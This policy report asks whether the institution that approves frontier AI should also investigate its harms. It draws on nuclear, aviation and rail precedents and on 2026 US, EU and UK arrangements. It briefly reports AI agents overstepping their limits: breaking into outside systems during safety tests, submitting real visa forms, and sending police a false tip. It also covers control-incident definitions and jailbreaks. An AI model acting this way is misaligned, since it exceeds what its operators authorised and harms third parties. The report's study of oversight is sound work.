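# Should the institution that approves an AI system also judge its harms later?

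## What approving a system and judging its harms involve

Governments forbid the sale or use of some products, such as medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors, until a public body has examined and approved them. Some people want the same for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Examiners do not catch every problem. When an approved product hurts people, somebody has to find out why, decide whether it stays in use, punish any wrongdoing and settle who pays.

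In many countries, whether the body that approves a product also judges its harms later depends on the product. Drug regulators generally decide both whether a medicine goes on sale and whether it is withdrawn, while accident boards with no licensing role investigate air crashes. AI is new enough that legislators can still choose between these arrangements.

### Approval before release

An approver is the public body that decides, before release, whether anyone may use a system. It may issue a licence or certificate, or run a test that decides the matter in practice because no developer would release a model that failed it.

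Licences are the oldest form of approval. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator of the airwaves, traces them back through an English law of 1552 on alehouses. Licensing shuts out anyone without a licence and puts duties on those who hold one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had both in mind when he asked Congress for an agency that could license powerful AI models and revoke the licences.

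Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches how an approval scheme might grow out of existing rules. Developers would first share the results of their own safety tests. Later, independent testers would run the tests, and eventually a regulator would use the results to decide whether a high-risk model could be released. Belfield calls this last stage "release gate" regulation. A regulator who was not satisfied could ask for more tests, extra safeguards around the model, or further training.

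### Four tasks after harm

Later review covers everything public bodies do after harm occurs. It has four parts, and a hypothetical case shows how they differ.

Suppose a developer submits a new model in January. The approver's staff check whether it will help people build weapons or break into computers, and whether it works reliably on engineering jobs of up to an hour. The model passes, and in March the approver licenses it on condition that the developer report any serious malfunction within ten days. An electricity distributor then uses the model to plan repairs to its lines, in jobs that run for most of a week. In September, four days into one of these jobs, the model loses track of which lines it has marked as out of service and sends power down one that a crew is repairing. Two workers suffer burns, and a town loses electricity for the night.

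*Finding the cause* comes first. Somebody has to collect the logs, rerun the model on the same job and interview people at both companies. They find that the model makes this mistake only in jobs longer than about two days, much longer than any the approver tested. They also find that the distributor had switched off the step where an engineer confirmed each change, and that the developer had known since July of two incidents at another customer that almost caused harm, and had told nobody.

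*Ordering correction or withdrawal* cannot wait for all of that, because other firms are running the same model on long jobs this week. Someone with legal power must decide within days, on partial evidence, whether to suspend it everywhere, limit it to short jobs or leave it alone while the developer prepares a fix. Leaving a faulty model running can cause more harm, but so can restricting it unnecessarily, since some of those firms may depend on it for work that keeps people safe.

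*Punishing a breach* applies only when someone has broken a rule. The accident may not have involved a breach, because the model had passed every test the approver set. The developer's silence in July did break a rule, and would have done so even if nobody had been burned. A fine for that silence requires a clear rule, proof and a chance for the developer to respond.

*Deciding who compensates whom* involves people who hold no licence, such as the two workers and the shopkeepers whose freezers thawed. They claim against the distributor, which blames the developer, which cites its licence. Somebody then has to rule on whether passing the approver's tests shows that the developer took reasonable care, which is hard to do without asking whether the tests were any good.

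The four tasks can interfere with each other. An engineer who expects an interview to lead to a fine has good reason to say little. In *An Independent Safety Organization*, Kato, Weinstock and colleagues (1985) found this problem in how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, investigated mishaps at the plants. People in the industry saw the inquiries as adversarial because the staff who ran them also enforced the rules. Kato and colleagues recommended separating fact-finding from the judgment on whether a plant had complied. In transport, Congress has also separated the search for causes from compensation. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Planes, Trains & Automobiles* explains, people suing for damages may not use the federal accident board's reports as evidence, so companies have less to fear from being frank.

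A country could divide the review of a harm among several institutions. The approver could order corrections, while an investigator looks for causes and an adjudicator (a court or tribunal) decides fines and compensation. An investigator here is a body that explains incidents and recommends changes but doesn't punish or award damages. A country could also give all these tasks to one agency. Most of the disagreement is about which tasks the approver can safely keep.

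### How far apart the two jobs can be

Approving a system and judging its harms can be separated to different degrees. With the least separation, the same staff do both jobs, so the team that chose the one-hour tests in January also investigates at the distributor's control room in September. That team understands the tests best, but it also has the most reason to defend them.

An agency can instead separate the work internally by giving the inquiry to another of its own offices. Much then depends on whom the head of that office answers to. Kato and colleagues compared two versions for the NRC. In one, the investigators would report to the executive who ran the agency's day-to-day operations. In the other, they would bypass everyone who handled licensing and enforcement and report to the commissioners at the top. Internal separation is also easy to undo. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010),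 in *The Public Management of Risk*, describe how the US Department of Energy had one office that mainly oversaw compliance with safety standards and another that mainly investigated accidents, then announced a single new office to take over the enforcement work of both.

A further step is to have a different agency under the same minister investigate harms. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, began this way, inside the Department of Transportation. The investigators and approvers then share only one boss, the minister, but a minister who has publicly backed an approval may not welcome a finding against it.

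An independent board has no such minister. It has its own budget and leadership, and it can publish a finding that embarrasses the approver without permission from anyone in the approver's chain of command. But it usually cannot make anyone act on its advice.

Courts are the most separate from the institution that approves a system. Ministers cannot instruct a judge how to decide a case, and a court can compel testimony and enforce its orders. But a court has to wait until someone brings a case, and it answers the legal question before it, which may not be the question an engineer would ask. Hiriart and colleagues note that courts hold most of the enforcement power for defective products.

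In this report, integration means giving approval and later review to one body, and separation means giving them to two bodies that do not answer to each other. Internal separation, in which different units of one body do the two jobs, therefore counts as integration. Two agencies under one minister are a borderline case.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse with this one

The best-known break-up of a safety regulator, that of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, separated the promotion of an industry from its regulation. That is a different issue from whether the institution that approves a system should also judge its harms.

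Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and in 1954 told the commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to keep it safe. According to *Our History*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a growing number of critics in the 1960s thought the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting. An official history hosted by the NRC describes the AEC's roles as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

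The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) first tried separating its regulators from the rest of the agency internally. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) recounts that it put the regulatory staff under their own director in 1961 and moved them to offices in another Maryland town two years later. Regulation remained a small part of the agency. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (Senate Committee on Government Operations, 1974) reports that regulation took $9 million of the AEC's $239 million for developing and regulating civilian reactors in fiscal 1969. By 1974 its share had risen to only 14 per cent, or $54 million of $386 million. The regulators numbered 1,400 in an agency of 7,439. They owned one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while the whole AEC had $9.7 billion of technical facilities.

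In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the U.S. Congress declared that separating the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing and regulation from its other work was in the public interest. Two new agencies opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). By Buck's count, 6,320 employees went to the agency that would develop energy technology and 1,970 went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

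The NRC still both licensed reactors and investigated accidents at them. The physicist Harold Lewis made the first proposal for an independent nuclear safety board in 1977, two years after the NRC began operating. The regulator also remained focused on approving plants after it lost the duty to promote nuclear power. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put overall safety first. An AI agency with no duty to promote AI could also put approvals ahead of safety.

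Separating the regulator from the firm is a separate issue. It concerns who pays for the tests, whether officials may leave for jobs at the companies they oversaw, and whether a developer may assess its own system. Belfield's move from company-run tests to independent ones is an example of this kind of separation. In the invented case, the approver could be wholly independent of the developer, with no gifts, shared staff or fees, and it would still be reviewing its own decision in September. Conversely, an investigator with no ties to the approver sometimes borrows experts from industry.

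Real institutions often combine these problems, which is partly why people confuse them. Hiriart and colleagues write that for many years Canada's Department of Transport ran airports and air traffic control, set safety standards, licensed airlines and crews, enforced its own rules and investigated crashes. As concern grew about the department's independence from the industry, the government created a separate aviation safety board. This took investigations away from the licensing authority, but by itself it didn't stop the department from both operating airports and regulating them.

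### Capture, self-review bias and scarce expertise

Capture means that a public body comes to serve the firms it oversees, or the politicians who control it, instead of the public. It can involve bribery, but it can also happen slowly and legally. The former communications chairman gives broadcasting as an example. Officials originally expected licensed stations to provide a diversity of voices, competition and fairness. Those expectations weakened or disappeared at the industry's urging, until the licences mainly protected the businesses that held them. A captured approver that also judges harms might approve a weak model and later accept a weak excuse for the harm it caused. If a second body judges the harms, the developer has to win over both, which is the reasoning behind Hiriart and colleagues' economic model of two monitors. How much this helps depends largely on whether the second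 body is harder to win over than the first.

Self-review bias is the tendency to find less fault with a decision because one made it. It can occur without dishonesty or outside pressure. The official who settled on one-hour tests had reasons, perhaps good ones, and still remembers them when reviewing the harm in September. The distributor did fail by switching off the confirmation step, and it is tempting for the official to end the review there. Rules on gifts and outside jobs don't address this bias. Having different people review the harm might help even if they work in the same agency, although colleagues have loyalties to each other and everyone in an agency shares its reputation.

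Scarce expertise is a reason not to create a separate investigator. Whoever investigates the September accident must understand how the model behaves over several days of work, and the people who know most about this are at the developer and the approver. A second body would have to hire from the same small pool or wait while its own staff learn. It may also have too little to do. In the mid-1980s, Kato and colleagues counted eight to ten nuclear events a year that deserved a full inquiry. They estimated that an independent board would need fewer than about 125 employees, and thought an agency that small would struggle to remain viable. They preferred an office of about 80 inside the NRC, reporting to the commissioners, with a separate board to be considered if the caseload grew. An investigator for frontier AI could also have too few cases, since Belfield put the number of companies that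 mattered most in 2024 at five to ten. But one model can have millions of users, so the number of developers may be a poor guide to the number of incidents.

### When the approver is part of the cause

In the invented case, the approver chose the tests that missed the fault. If it had tried the model on a four-day job, it might have found the problem in February, and the developer, knowing that such a test was coming, might have found it sooner. A full explanation of the accident therefore has to include the approver's own choices, which may have contributed to it. This would be true even if every official were fair-minded, so it is a separate concern from bias.

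At Three Mile Island, for example, the plant's owner had trained its control-room operators to the standard that the NRC required. The presidential commission called that standard "shallow" and inadequate for responding to the accident, as Time reported in *Energy*. An inquiry limited to whether the company had complied would have found that it had and missed the inadequate standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61* makes the general point that poor rules or poor oversight can help cause an accident, and that the transport board, unlike the NRC, is separate from the bodies responsible for rules and oversight.

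It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. Kato and colleagues reviewed six NRC investigations, including the one into Three Mile Island, and found no instance of bias. They still saw a potential conflict of interest, because something the NRC had done or failed to do might have contributed to an event. They had little time and relied heavily on interviews, so the lack of evidence of bias is only modestly reassuring.

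Congress had asked the NRC to produce that study, and the NRC hired the laboratory where Kato and colleagues worked. The commission had already decided in 1980 that it did not need an independent board to oversee it. According to the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, its chairman told a House subcommittee in 1986, after the commission had received the study, that its investigations had no major deficiencies that would justify such a board. The commission may well have been right, but it was again judging its own work.

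## Who approves AI systems and who examines their failures today

The United States, the European Union and Britain do not license frontier models. But US federal agencies test the strongest models before release, and critics argue that a developer can no longer launch one without the government's consent. The same agencies ask developers to report incidents, but the developers do most of the investigating. EU law mostly assigns certification and later enforcement to different bodies, but it gives both jobs to the same body for some of the most sensitive systems that police forces use.

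### Tests before release in the United States

Federal testing of frontier models began with voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2024 with a testing centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 the department updated both agreements and added ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the centre tests the three added companies' models in classified environments.

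The administration has since adopted "super intelligence" as its term for advanced AI, and the centre has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties besides testing, including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission over a much stronger conflict between promotion and oversight. CAISSI's conflict is milder because it cannot license anything, but its staff still have a reason to want American models to succeed.

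President Trump brought in the security agencies with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on June 2, 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

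The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", whom it and the government choose together. The partners get the model before the public so that they can strengthen their defences.

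This benchmark covers only hacking. CAISSI's own evaluations also cover biological and chemical weapons, but neither programme is meant to check whether a model can plan electrical repairs for four days without losing track of which lines are live. All of these tests could have missed the fault in the invented case.

The White House finished its AI model evaluation framework at the start of August but did not publish it. An official confirmed that it was final but did not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that people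 in the industry worried that firms that were not briefed would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the document. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

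### Why critics call it licensing

Most of the evidence for calling this de facto licensing comes from June and July, before the framework was complete. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

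The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because any developer that had watched the government act against Anthropic would think hard before refusing a request. Conner wrote that article too, so the two pieces are one person's argument. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who usually worries about too much regulation, told Semafor much the same thing.

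The White House denies that it approves models, and on paper the order supports that denial. Section 3(c) bars reading the framework as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Developers can legally stay out of the framework.

Both descriptions could be accurate. GPT-5.6's developer waited for consent that the order did not require. This was only one launch, though, and the public record doesn't show whether the decision depended on a test result. Officials may have only wanted to give the partners time to secure their systems. If the agencies' test results do determine when a company can launch, then the agencies are approvers, even if the White House describes them differently.

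The denial also makes later review harder. In the invented case, an investigator could begin with the January licence, the one-hour tests behind it and the condition about reporting malfunctions. After a harm involving a model that went through the federal process, an investigator might find only a classified score and a request that officials describe as voluntary. The developer would also have trouble arguing in court that the government had judged its model safe.

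### Certification in Europe and testing in Britain

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems in a "high-risk" category, which includes some AI that helps run electricity supplies, sort job applicants or identify faces. A provider must show that such a system meets the requirements before selling it. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider makes this assessment itself. Outside certification matters mainly for biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, and for AI in products that already need such certification, such as some medical devices.

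A notified body certifies products before sale. It is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has authorised to do these checks. After sale, responsibility passes to a public regulator called a market surveillance authority, which can investigate the product and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. The notified body can suspend its certificate, but it does not make the final decision on whether the product stays on the market.

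If the invented model counted as high-risk because of its role in the electricity supply, its developer alone would have assessed it. The market surveillance authority investigating the workers' burns would have no earlier approval of its own to defend, but it would also have no independent test results from before the sale.

Article 43(1) of the Act makes an exception for biometric systems that go through outside certification and will be used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. For these systems, the market surveillance authority itself acts as the notified body. In a member state, this is the data protection regulator or another authority that meets similar conditions of independence. For most EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

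This keeps private certifiers away from sensitive police systems, but it also integrates approval and later oversight in an area where mistakes can deprive people of their liberty. If a face-recognition system that the authority certified leads officers to arrest the wrong people, the same authority oversees the system afterwards. A provider can sometimes avoid certification by following the EU's official technical standards in full, and then the authority has no certificate of its own to review.

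General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules, and their developers don't need approval to release them. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. It therefore handles several of the tasks that follow a harm, but since it never approved the model, it isn't reviewing its own decision.

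Only part of this system is in effect so far. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over them on August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including biometrics, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Because the high-risk rules do not apply yet, nobody can observe how an authority treats a system that it certified under Article 43(1).

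Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests AI systems but has no power to approve or block them. Leading developers have let it test their models before release, but they can refuse. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1.

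### Incident reports and the search for causes

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had taken actions nobody had requested, and the Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

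The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". On October 15 they began a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of designing a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its safeguards.

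According to the White House, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. That fits the preference the vice president expressed in September for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A developer that keeps quiet therefore more clearly risks angering the administration than being fined. After the export controls in June, the risk of angering the administration may be enough to make some companies report.

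The day after the meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It consists of ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test agents, meaning AI systems that can carry out tasks on their own. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

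The agencies want to learn about agents that cross a boundary on their own. The boundary need not involve computer security, and their examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised control of physical machinery. When someone hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies do not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident, because an adversary directed them.

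The practices also leave most of the investigation to the developer. The developer should preserve and analyse the evidence, then strengthen its containment of the agent before restarting it. It should also tell the people affected and notify the government. Hoefer adds that the agencies want developers to reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause, and that developers can share incidents and near misses with all three agencies.

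NIST, the NSA and CISA both test models and receive incident reports. NIST runs unclassified evaluations through CAISI. The NSA and CISA help run the classified benchmark, and the NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered model. The Treasury shares responsibility for the benchmark but does not receive reports under the October guidance. Michael's reporting system will belong to the department that contains the NSA.

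The most awkward case could arise at the NSA if its director decided that a model fell below the threshold and the model later broke into a hospital's computers. The report would then go to the agency whose judgment was in question. The agencies could still pass reports to staff who took no part in the tests. The United States has combined testing with the collection of incident reports, but for now the agencies leave much of the investigation, including finding the causes, to the company whose product failed.

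The new definition also has a gap, as the invented case shows. The model made its mistake while doing an authorised job. Officials might call this a control incident, since the model broke an implicit rule against endangering the crew. They might equally call it an ordinary mistake within that job, and the guidance is less clear about such mistakes.

Other federal work on reporting remains unfinished. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May, and the agency's later report covered malfunction and misuse as well as attacks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists among the matters to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, who would blame each other for the workers' burns. A separate rule requiring cyber incidents to be reported was still awaiting White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting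 Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

California has already made some reports compulsory. Under SB 53, a 2025 law, large frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines critical safety incidents fairly narrowly. A loss of control over a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury, so the definition would exclude many of the events that interest the federal agencies.

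New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reports and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither state approves models before release, so the officials who receive the reports will not be reviewing their own approvals.

The EU's high-risk rules will require a provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The usual limit is 15 days, but it falls to 10 after a death and 2 after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate, as under the American guidance, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This gives a public investigator a better chance of examining the system as it was when it failed.

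### Correction, punishment and compensation

Under the October guidance, the developer decides when its agent is safe to restart after an incident. The agencies advise on containment but do not claim the power to keep the agent switched off. When the government wanted to restrict Mythos and Fable in June, it turned to export controls, which exist mainly to keep technology out of foreign hands.

Export controls can take effect quickly, but they are an awkward way to correct a malfunction because they govern who may receive a model. In the invented case, an official might want to limit the model to jobs of less than two days while the developer works on a fix, which export controls don't directly do. The Commerce Department, which issued the controls, also contains NIST and therefore CAISI, so the tester and the office that restricted the models answer to the same secretary.

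The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model at short notice. It wants Congress to define a temporary power to do so, require the government to disclose its use, and let the courts review it. Members of Congress have also proposed new institutions, including a regulator in the Commerce Department and one in Senator Edward Markey's plan, but none of these proposals is law.

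Prosecutors and other enforcement bodies mostly handle punishment. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use agents to take data unlawfully. That fits a criminal who directs an agent better than a developer whose agent leaves its test environment, because federal computer-crime law usually requires intent and a control incident, by definition, involves actions that nobody instructed. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, such as a failure to report.

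None of these arrangements includes a special tribunal to compensate people harmed by AI systems, so claims go to ordinary courts. This gives developers a reason to be less candid. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a frank incident report exactly what a company knew and when. Congress dealt with this problem in transport by barring the accident board's reports from damages cases. Agencies cannot give AI developers the same protection through voluntary guidance.

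### Who investigated the incidents of 2026

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that by early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. One OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported two more security breaches on August 4, hours after the White House briefed it and other companies on the testing framework, according to Semafor.

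In a case like the Hugging Face breach, the company that was breached can see what the agent did on its servers, while the developer has the agent's instructions, the record of its earlier steps and the design of the test. An inquiry into the break-in alone could find the weakness that the agent exploited without asking why the developer let it reach an outside system. The developer is best placed to answer that question but also has the most to lose from answering it.

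Anthropic's October disclosures show how much can depend on a company's own investigations. Anthropic had told a model to complete a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised.

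Anthropic reported the episode itself, and its account covers part of its own role, since the company was responsible for the practice page that failed. The State Department could check its own website and visa records, but it needed Anthropic's evidence to learn what the model had been told to do and why it looked for another form.

Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic found out in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised how long the company had taken to detect and report the tip. An inquiry into the model's behaviour alone would explain why it sent the tip, but an investigator would have to examine Anthropic's monitoring to learn why nobody there noticed for about two months. METR, an outside evaluator, looked at that monitoring when it reviewed the company's risk report in October.

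A government tester, like a developer, could end up investigating an incident it helped cause. Suppose a public institute switched off a model's safeguards to measure what it could do but left it connected to the internet, and the model attacked a stranger's software project. The institute could replay the test to learn why the model attacked, but that would not explain why the institute left the connection open. The developer would also have an interest in where the blame fell, because it trained the model. If each published its own inquiry, one might cover what the other left out, but both inquiries would come from parties involved in the incident.

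## The case for a separate investigator

Accident investigators in aviation also work with people who hold the evidence and have something to lose. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator contribute evidence and expertise, but a board that none of them controls draws the conclusions. People who want a similar board for AI argue that a regulator cannot credibly explain an accident it may have helped to cause, and that witnesses speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them.

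### An accident can implicate the regulator

On May 11, 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire in its cargo hold and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had shipped old oxygen generators, the canisters that supply passengers' masks, on the flight without the safety caps that stop them from going off. The hold met the standards of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States. The FAA did not require smoke detectors or extinguishers in this type of hold, because a fire was supposed to use up the oxygen in the sealed space and go out. But the canisters produced more oxygen, so the fire kept burning.

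The National Transportation Safety Board faulted the contractor and the airline, but it also listed the FAA's failure to require detectors and extinguishers among the causes. The board had recommended them after a fire in 1988, and the FAA had decided they cost too much. If the investigators had worked for the FAA, they would have had to report that their own employer's decision contributed to 110 deaths.

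Congress had this kind of conflict in mind when it made the NTSB fully independent. The board opened in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, and depended on the department for money and administrative support. In the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, Congress noted that the board might have to criticise other agencies and their officials, and declared that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest of the government. The board left the department in April 1975. By contrast, the same Congress let the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigate accidents at the reactors it licensed.

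The concern goes back at least to 1935, when a crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The federal Bureau of Air Commerce wrote the safety rules, investigated crashes and ran the radio beacons that guided pilots. Its inquiry faulted the airline, but a Senate committee put much of the blame on the bureau's navigation aids. Congress created a separate Air Safety Board in 1938, but President Roosevelt abolished it two years later.

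The ValuJet case shows that a separate board can find fault with a regulator. It doesn't show that the FAA would have hidden the same finding, and Kato and colleagues found no bias when they reviewed the nuclear regulator's investigations. But separation also helps when the approver did nothing wrong. People who distrust an approver have little reason to change their minds if it clears itself, whereas a finding by an outside board might persuade some of them.

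### Witnesses talk more freely when they don't fear punishment

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

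The FAA responded in 1975 by collecting reports of near misses and promising limited immunity to people who sent them. It soon recognised that pilots would hesitate to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 it handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which had no power over pilots. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns, and it has received more than two million reports.

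That total is encouraging, but nobody knows how many of those people would have reported to the FAA anyway. The immunity and the removal of names may also have mattered more than the change of agency.

An AI developer also has more to fear than a pilot does, because a promise not to punish won't stop customers from leaving or the share price from falling. An engineer might want to tell a neutral investigator about near misses, but their employer might not want them to. This is why accident boards promise not to punish but also have the legal power to demand evidence.

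### How governments build accident boards

The NTSB has five members. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The members can subpoena witnesses and documents, but only the FAA can ground an aircraft, fine an airline or change a safety rule. The board does have one adjudicative role, hearing appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended.

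The members' independence has limits. By law, the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown challenged the dismissal in court.

Most other countries follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. Since 2016 ICAO has required every country to have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulators and of anyone else who could interfere. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based, may each send a representative.

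A similar rule could help with AI, since a model built in one country often causes harm in another. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. Under a rule like ICAO's, Australia would have led the investigation, and the United States could have sent a representative because the developer is American.

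The European Union adopted these principles in Regulation 996/2010. Each member state must have a permanent investigation authority that is "functionally independent" of the bodies that certify aircraft, license crews and run airports or air traffic control. An authority can therefore be part of a ministry as long as those bodies cannot direct its work, whereas Congress required more separation for the NTSB.

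Britain chose a similar arrangement for its railways after a crash at Ladbroke Grove in west London. On October 5, 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal there and hit an express, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. The Railway Inspectorate approved new signalling, enforced the safety rules and investigated accidents, so it had reason to examine its own record as well as the rail companies'. Its head told Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, that the inspectorate had taken too long to approve the signalling scheme, had not pursued problems vigorously enough and had trusted the companies too much.

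Cullen recommended a separate investigator in 2001 because an inquiry might have to examine the inspectorate's own decisions, and the public could reasonably doubt the inspectorate's independence. He was also concerned that the possibility of prosecution made witnesses guarded and delayed the lessons. The courts fined the train operator in 2004 and the successor to the company that ran the tracks in 2007. If the public had had to wait for those cases to learn why the trains collided, other drivers might have kept passing badly placed signals.

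Parliament created the Rail Accident Investigation Branch in 2003, and it began work in October 2005. It is part of the Department for Transport, but its chief inspector reports directly to the minister, and the rail regulator has no authority over it. The branch can therefore criticise the regulator fairly easily, but it may find it harder to criticise the minister who oversees its department.

### From notification to the regulator's reply

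An American air accident investigation begins when the airline notifies the NTSB, which it must do immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents in which nobody was hurt. AI developers have no equivalent federal duty, and the delays can be long. OpenAI learned in August of the June 2026 breach of the Australian portal. According to Johnson, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox.

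A reportable event is harder to define for a model than for an aircraft. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This would be a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakened one of the claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours.

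Ortega's proposal covers only extreme threats to national security, but the same approach could work for ordinary safety. Suppose the developer in the invented case had claimed in writing that the model kept an accurate record of live power lines. The near misses in July would have weakened that claim, and the developer would have had to report them two months before the workers were burned.

After a crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until the investigating board takes custody of them. An AI investigator would need the exact version of the model, its instructions, the record of its actions and the settings the customer had chosen. This evidence is easier to lose than wreckage, because a developer can replace a model overnight and may delete logs on a schedule.

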